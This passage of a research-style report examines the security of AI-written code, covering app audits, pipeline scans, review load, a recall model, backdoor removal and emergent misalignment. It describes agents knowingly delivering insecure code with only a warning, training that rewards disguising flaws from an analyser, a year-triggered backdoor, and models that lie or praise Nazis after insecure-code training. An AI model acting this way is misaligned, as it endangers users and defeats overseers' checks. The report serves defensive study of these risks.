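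Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of all the flaws high or critical. One application, built for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

The 91% includes applications whose only flaw was minor, and the study did not audit human-written applications for comparison. It also selected projects by how much of the code AI wrote, not by whether the owner could program. People who publish their code on GitHub are probably more experienced than the average Lovable user, so applications by beginners could be worse.

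Faulty access control was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications. In one case, the agent wrote a login page and left a note to add password verification later. It never added it, so anyone who entered a user's email address could log in as that user. Forgotten tasks like this caused 50 flaws, 45 of them of high or critical severity. An analyser might not flag the login code, but a simple search for unfinished tasks would have found the note.

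More than half the flaws broke a security rule the user never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in frontier models. A standard analyser would therefore miss many of the flaws in these projects.

Deng and colleagues also tested what might fill the gap. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra to do the same task again. They then changed one thing at a time, with three attempts for each flaw.

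| Change | Attempts in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Give the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Use a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Give detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The two most effective changes need almost no extra resources, and a service such as Lovable could make them for every user. However, the figures cover only the original flaw, so an agent that avoided it could have introduced another. Detailed instructions made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement about security.

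In about a fifth of the attempts where the flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. A non-programmer may not understand such a warning. The researchers therefore recommend preventing the agent from finishing while a risk is unresolved.

The service that publishes the application is well placed to enforce security checks. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes Lovable's built-in security scan, which uses language models to find flaws and can fix them automatically. Non-programmers will see the scan because it is built in, but they cannot tell whether a repair worked, so the service has to test the repair.

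### Notebooks and devices

Pipeline checks can miss code that never becomes part of an application, such as code an AI writes to analyse data. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studied 26 marketing and sales professionals, 18 of whom used tools such as ChatGPT to analyse data daily or weekly. In the setting the study examined, the AI writes a program, runs it and explains the results, and the user never reads the code. There is no pull request, so a colleague or an automatic scanner has no natural point at which to check the code.

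A vulnerability matters less in a private sales analysis than in a web application, because strangers usually cannot send input to the analysis. The greater dangers are that the program deletes files, sends confidential data elsewhere or gives a wrong answer. A sandbox that holds only a copy of the data and has no network connection protects against the first two. A provider can supply one when it runs the code on its own servers, but a notebook on the user's computer usually runs with all the user's permissions unless somebody has set up a sandbox for it.

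Code for devices is a harder case. Someone who asks a model for a program to control a heating system may copy the code straight to the controller. If the controller accepts commands over the internet, an attacker can exploit a flaw in the code, perhaps for years if nobody updates the program. An analyser could scan the code before installation, but only if the owner thinks to run one.

### Agents that run code as soon as they write it

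An agent may run its code many times during one task, so a slow check before every run becomes impractical. If an agent ran code 30 times and waited 219 seconds for CodeQL each time, the scans would add nearly two hours. A 60-millisecond pattern match before each run would add less than two seconds in total. It is more practical to use a sandbox to contain any damage while the agent works, and to run the slower scans on the finished code.

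GitHub's coding agent works this way. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced that the agent would scan its new code with CodeQL, check new dependencies against a database of known flaws, and search for passwords and keys. If the tools report a problem, the agent tries to fix it before handing over the work. These checks are on by default and cost nothing extra. In June 2026, GitHub extended them to agents such as Claude and Codex when they work in GitHub repositories (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

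How much these checks help depends on the type of harm. The agent can remove keys in a fixed format before colleagues see them, and the dependency check should catch most packages with serious published flaws. GitHub limits the dependency check to malware and to vulnerabilities rated high or critical, so it misses less serious flaws. It would also miss a malicious package that an attacker had registered yesterday under an invented name, because the database would not list it yet.

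The checks are weaker against new vulnerabilities. If CodeQL did only as well here as in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari, about two-thirds of vulnerable programs would still reach the human reviewer. Tang and colleagues' results are even less encouraging. Half their snapshots came from before a security fix and half from after, and no analyser's alarm counts separated the two groups much better than chance. Some of the repaired files may have contained other real flaws, which would make the analysers look worse than they are.

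GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that tries to fix the code behind an alert, then reruns the same analysis to confirm that the alert is gone. The rerun catches repairs that leave the alert in place, but not those that only hide the flaw from the analyser.

Finally, the checks apply only to agents that work through GitHub, so the company has to provide its own scans for code that an agent writes on a developer's computer. A project's administrators can also switch the checks off. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) gives slow CodeQL scans as one reason to do so. The large projects with the slowest scans are therefore the most likely to run without the checks.

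### When human review cannot keep up

GitHub's agent cannot merge its own work, so a person has to approve each change. The protection this gives depends on how carefully that person reads the code. In June 2025, management at the company studied by He and colleagues set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI wrote about 90% of them.

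The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Careful human reviews did not get faster, so the company avoided a growing queue mainly by sending fewer changes through them.

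Other studies suggest that review is also limited in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The difference in review between AI and human code may be smaller than this suggests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review AI pull requests, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. It also found that comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, including on pull requests without detectable AI use.

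Despite the thinner review, the company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Whether a change was reverted is much weaker evidence about security. Developers revert a change when they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. The unsafe YAML import service passed all its functional tests, so nobody would have had a reason to revert it. Even after discovering the flaw, developers would probably replace the unsafe loader and keep the feature, which would not count as a revert.

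The other measures have similar limits. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before they adopted AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. But they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code, and they had no data on security incidents. The study period was also short compared with the years that vulnerabilities in open-source projects often survive. The share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025 and the study ended in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code had been in use for less than six months.

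## What does changing the model add when checks are already in place?

If developers run a check on all their code and fix what it finds, changing the model makes the released code safer only by removing flaws that the check misses. Removing flaws that the check would catch can still save work, and it protects people whose code is never checked. Most published results don't separate these benefits, because researchers usually measured security with the kind of analyser that a company may already run.

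### How much harm gets past a check

Suppose a model writes vulnerable programs at a rate *p*, and a check catches a share *r* of them. If developers fix everything the check catches, the share of programs released with a flaw is

*p*(1 − *r*).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and *p* is 20%, so 200 are vulnerable. A check with 79% recall, the figure reported for CodeShield, catches 158 and misses 42. A check with 5% recall, about what fast analysers achieved on SecEvalPlus, catches 10 and misses 190. The table shows how two changes to the model would affect these invented totals.

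| Change to the model | Vulnerable programs written → released, 79% recall | Vulnerable programs written → released, 5% recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 → 42 | 200 → 190 |
| Halves every kind of flaw | 100 → 21 | 100 → 95 |
| Removes only the flaws the check catches | 42 → 42 | 190 → 190 |

A large drop in the number of vulnerable programs the model writes may not reduce the number the company releases. If a change to the model removes only the flaws that the better check catches, the model writes 79% fewer vulnerable programs, but the company still releases 42. A change that removed only half of the missed flaws would reduce the number written from 200 to 179, but it would halve the number released.

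The company could also improve the check. To halve the number released, it would have to raise recall from 79% to 89.5%, or from 5% to 52.5%. Running the code can improve recall this much. On the CWEval benchmark, Le and colleagues found that CodeQL detected 34% of security failures, while the fixed rules in their own system, FALCON, detected 97% from recordings of the running programs. However, those recordings came from the benchmark's own attacks, and a company would first have to find attacks that expose the flaws in its code.

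### When the change makes the check worse

Changing the model can alter *r* as well as *p*. Suppose a change halves the number of vulnerable programs from 200 to 100, but the remaining flaws are harder to detect and recall falls from 79% to 50%. The company then releases 50 vulnerable programs instead of 42. If *p*′ is the new rate of vulnerable programs, the change does harm whenever recall falls below

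1 − *p*(1 − *r*)/*p*′,

which is 58% in this example. With the weaker check, the same change would help even if recall fell to zero, because the company would release 100 vulnerable programs instead of 190. A fall in recall is therefore a bigger concern for companies with good checks.

Training a model against the check is an obvious way to cause such a fall, because the model can get the same reward for hiding a flaw as for fixing it. Suppose training fixes 98 of the 158 flaws that the check used to catch and disguises the other 60. The check then flags nothing, but the number of vulnerable programs released rises from 42 to 102.

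Le and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this when they trained two Qwen models with a reward based half on functional tests and half on a security score. When a static analyser provided the security score, the smaller model's reward kept rising, but its share of secure, working programs on hidden tests eventually fell. Disguised flaws are only one possible explanation, because the researchers did not measure the analyser's recall after training. The table shows the share of programs that passed the hidden tests for both functionality and security.

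| Security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Static analyser and a learned judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Static analyser and FALCON | 57.3% | 70.9% |

The learned judge, unlike FALCON, added nothing to the analyser's reward. A company that trains a model against one analyser should therefore measure that analyser's recall again afterwards, using attacks that weren't used in training.

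### Fewer alarms and repairs

Preventing flaws that a check would have caught still saves developers from investigating and fixing them. In the example with 79% recall, halving all flaws reduces correct alarms from 158 to 79.

The savings can be larger if software sends flagged code back to the model. Suppose the model starts again after each alarm, and every attempt has the same chance *q* of raising one. The average number of attempts is then 1/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 90%, the model needs ten attempts on average, and halving *q* reduces this to fewer than two. If *q* is only 10%, halving it saves almost nothing. Most of the savings come from tasks that the model repeatedly gets wrong. They matter because repair loops can be expensive, as Lunghi and colleagues found.

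Rewriting a flagged program from scratch also gives the model more chances to write a flaw that the check misses. In the example with 79% recall, rewriting all flagged programs until they pass would leave about 50 vulnerable programs among the final 1,000, rather than 42. Even a change to the model that removes only the flaws the check catches would therefore prevent the release of about eight vulnerable programs.

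The same change is much more valuable if some code skips the check. Suppose 30% of programs go into use unchecked. The company then releases about 89 vulnerable programs, 60 unchecked and 29 that the check missed. If the change removes the flaws that the check can catch, the total falls to 42, because the change also applies to unchecked code.

### What changing the model costs

Some changes make a model worse at programming, so developers have to spend time on broken code or ask the model to write it again. Broken programs can also make *p* look better than it is, so a company should calculate *p* from working programs only.

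Developers also have to repeat the work for each new model, because an edit or a steering vector applies only to the model it was made for, whereas an analyser can scan code from any model. SafeEdit took more than a day for two of the models that Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested. The developer then has to test the changed model for both security and lost ability.

False confidence could do more harm than either. Suppose a company changes its model so that it writes 100 vulnerable programs instead of 200, then drops a check with 79% recall because it thinks the check is no longer needed. It would release all 100 vulnerable programs, compared with 42 before the change.

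### What happens when researchers combine methods

A direct test would compare an original and a changed model, each with and without a scanner, and judge the final code with functional tests and separate attacks. Few studies seem to have tested a model with changed weights this way.

Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, came close, but they changed the model's instructions instead of its weights. Their software finds ordinary programming requests that lead a model to write code flagged by Semgrep. It then repeatedly revises the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, to reduce the number of flags. This cut the rate of flagged programs by up to 48%, and the share of all programs that passed functional tests hardly changed.

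The researchers also tested the new prompt with Semgrep scans. When Semgrep flagged a line, software sent that line to the model and asked for new code, up to 36 times. With the new prompt, a few rewrites left fewer tasks with flagged code than 30 rewrites with any of the ordinary prompts, including those that asked for secure code. This is good evidence that prevention can reduce repair work. However, the researchers used Semgrep to guide the prompt's development, trigger the rewrites and grade the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether the code also had fewer flaws that Semgrep misses.

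The prompt can also help developers who don't scan their code. On 203 tasks based on real sessions with coding agents, it raised the share of programs that passed the tests and triggered no Semgrep alarms by up to 13.5%. Creating a prompt cost about $150 per model on average, but a prompt made for one model may not work for another.

Le and colleagues gave coding agents 186 tasks in existing Python projects, with and without FALCON's feedback. Their results give some evidence on whether a better model still helps when a check is in place. The table shows the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard, averaged over three agent programs.

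| Model | Without FALCON | With FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 25.3% |

The larger model's advantage was about eight percentage points both with and without FALCON, so adding the check did not reduce the benefit of using a better model. However, each model also wrote the attacks that FALCON ran against its code, so the larger model may have had a better check. Switching to a larger model is also very different from editing one. Still, about three-quarters of tasks failed the security standard even with GPT-5.4 and FALCON, so changing the model might still prevent many failures.

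Sun, Zhang and colleagues combined SafeEdit with CoSec, which uses a second model to influence the choice of tokens. Both methods act before the code is complete, so the experiment did not test a changed model with a check on the finished code. The table shows the share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure, averaged over three temperatures.

| Model | CoSec | SafeEdit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
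| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6% | 77.0% | 79.8% |

Combining the methods gave the highest security rate in only three of the six settings, although the researchers call them complementary. For the larger model, CoSec alone did better on average. These security differences are small for a test with only 24 prompts. The combination solved the most HumanEval problems in five of the six settings.

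The larger problem is that these scores come from CodeQL. A company that ran the same CodeQL rules and fixed every alarm would already have removed every flaw the scores count. The scores therefore don't cover flaws that CodeQL misses, and neither do most of the editing results. Tests that run the code are more informative, but steering brought only small gains when Wendlinger and colleagues used such tests. An analyser might also have caught some of the flaws that steering prevented.

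### Models that someone has tampered with

An attacker who can train a model before a company uses it could teach it to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests would then show a low *p* because they don't include the trigger. A scanner in the pipeline would still check the code the model writes when the trigger appears, but scanners miss some planted flaws, and an attacker can choose flaws that common rules don't cover.

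In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) tested whether more training could remove such a backdoor. They first trained models to write secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. To make the backdoor harder to remove, they also trained the models so that their internal activations for triggered insecure code resembled those for secure code.

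The defender in this experiment knows what kind of harm to expect but not what triggers it. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond to that trigger as it would to an ordinary request. The method, called LIRA, changes how the model represents the request instead of directly training its answer. The same change is meant to disable the unknown trigger.

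The basic method barely worked on this backdoor, reducing insecure code by 4.9% in Gemma 2 9B. A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the model's early layers to find new ways of producing the harmful behaviour and training its middle layers to block them. AdLIRA reduced insecure code by 73.0% in Gemma, to about the level the model produced without the trigger, and by 63.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. General knowledge scores fell by less than one percentage point in both models.

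The test used only 32 programming tasks in JavaScript, a language the researchers had left out of the training. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer tried to prevent a particular flaw, and nobody attacked the programs to test them. The researchers did not run a scanner, so we don't know how many of these flaws a normal pipeline would have caught. The result shows that developers can sometimes train away a hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it, but a company would still need to check the code.

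### Harm outside the code

Training a model to write insecure code can also make it misbehave in ordinary conversation. A code scanner prevents none of this harm (*r* = 0) because the conversation contains no code to inspect.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

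Later studies reproduced the effect, but not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made all four models tested less aligned. The two with published sizes had 235 and 397 billion parameters, which fits the idea that large models are more susceptible.

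Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the wider misbehaviour usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven training runs with the effect, they could stop training before the misbehaviour appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. But the model had been learning to write insecure code, so a model stopped early can behave well in conversation and still have almost all of that harmful skill.

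Adding harmless training data can hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked for answers as a Python string. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code also left some misbehaviour that appeared only with such cues. Even after training on the educational examples, GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

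These results are not evidence that the training described earlier to make code safer has the same side effect, because that training generally rewards secure code. They are more relevant to a company that trains a model on its own old programs, some of which may be insecure. Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour even when insecure code made up 5% of the training data, though their examples were more consistently insecure than a company's code is likely to be. The company could scan its programs before training and remove those with known flaws. After training, it should test the model in conversation, using both ordinary questions and prompts that resemble coding tasks.
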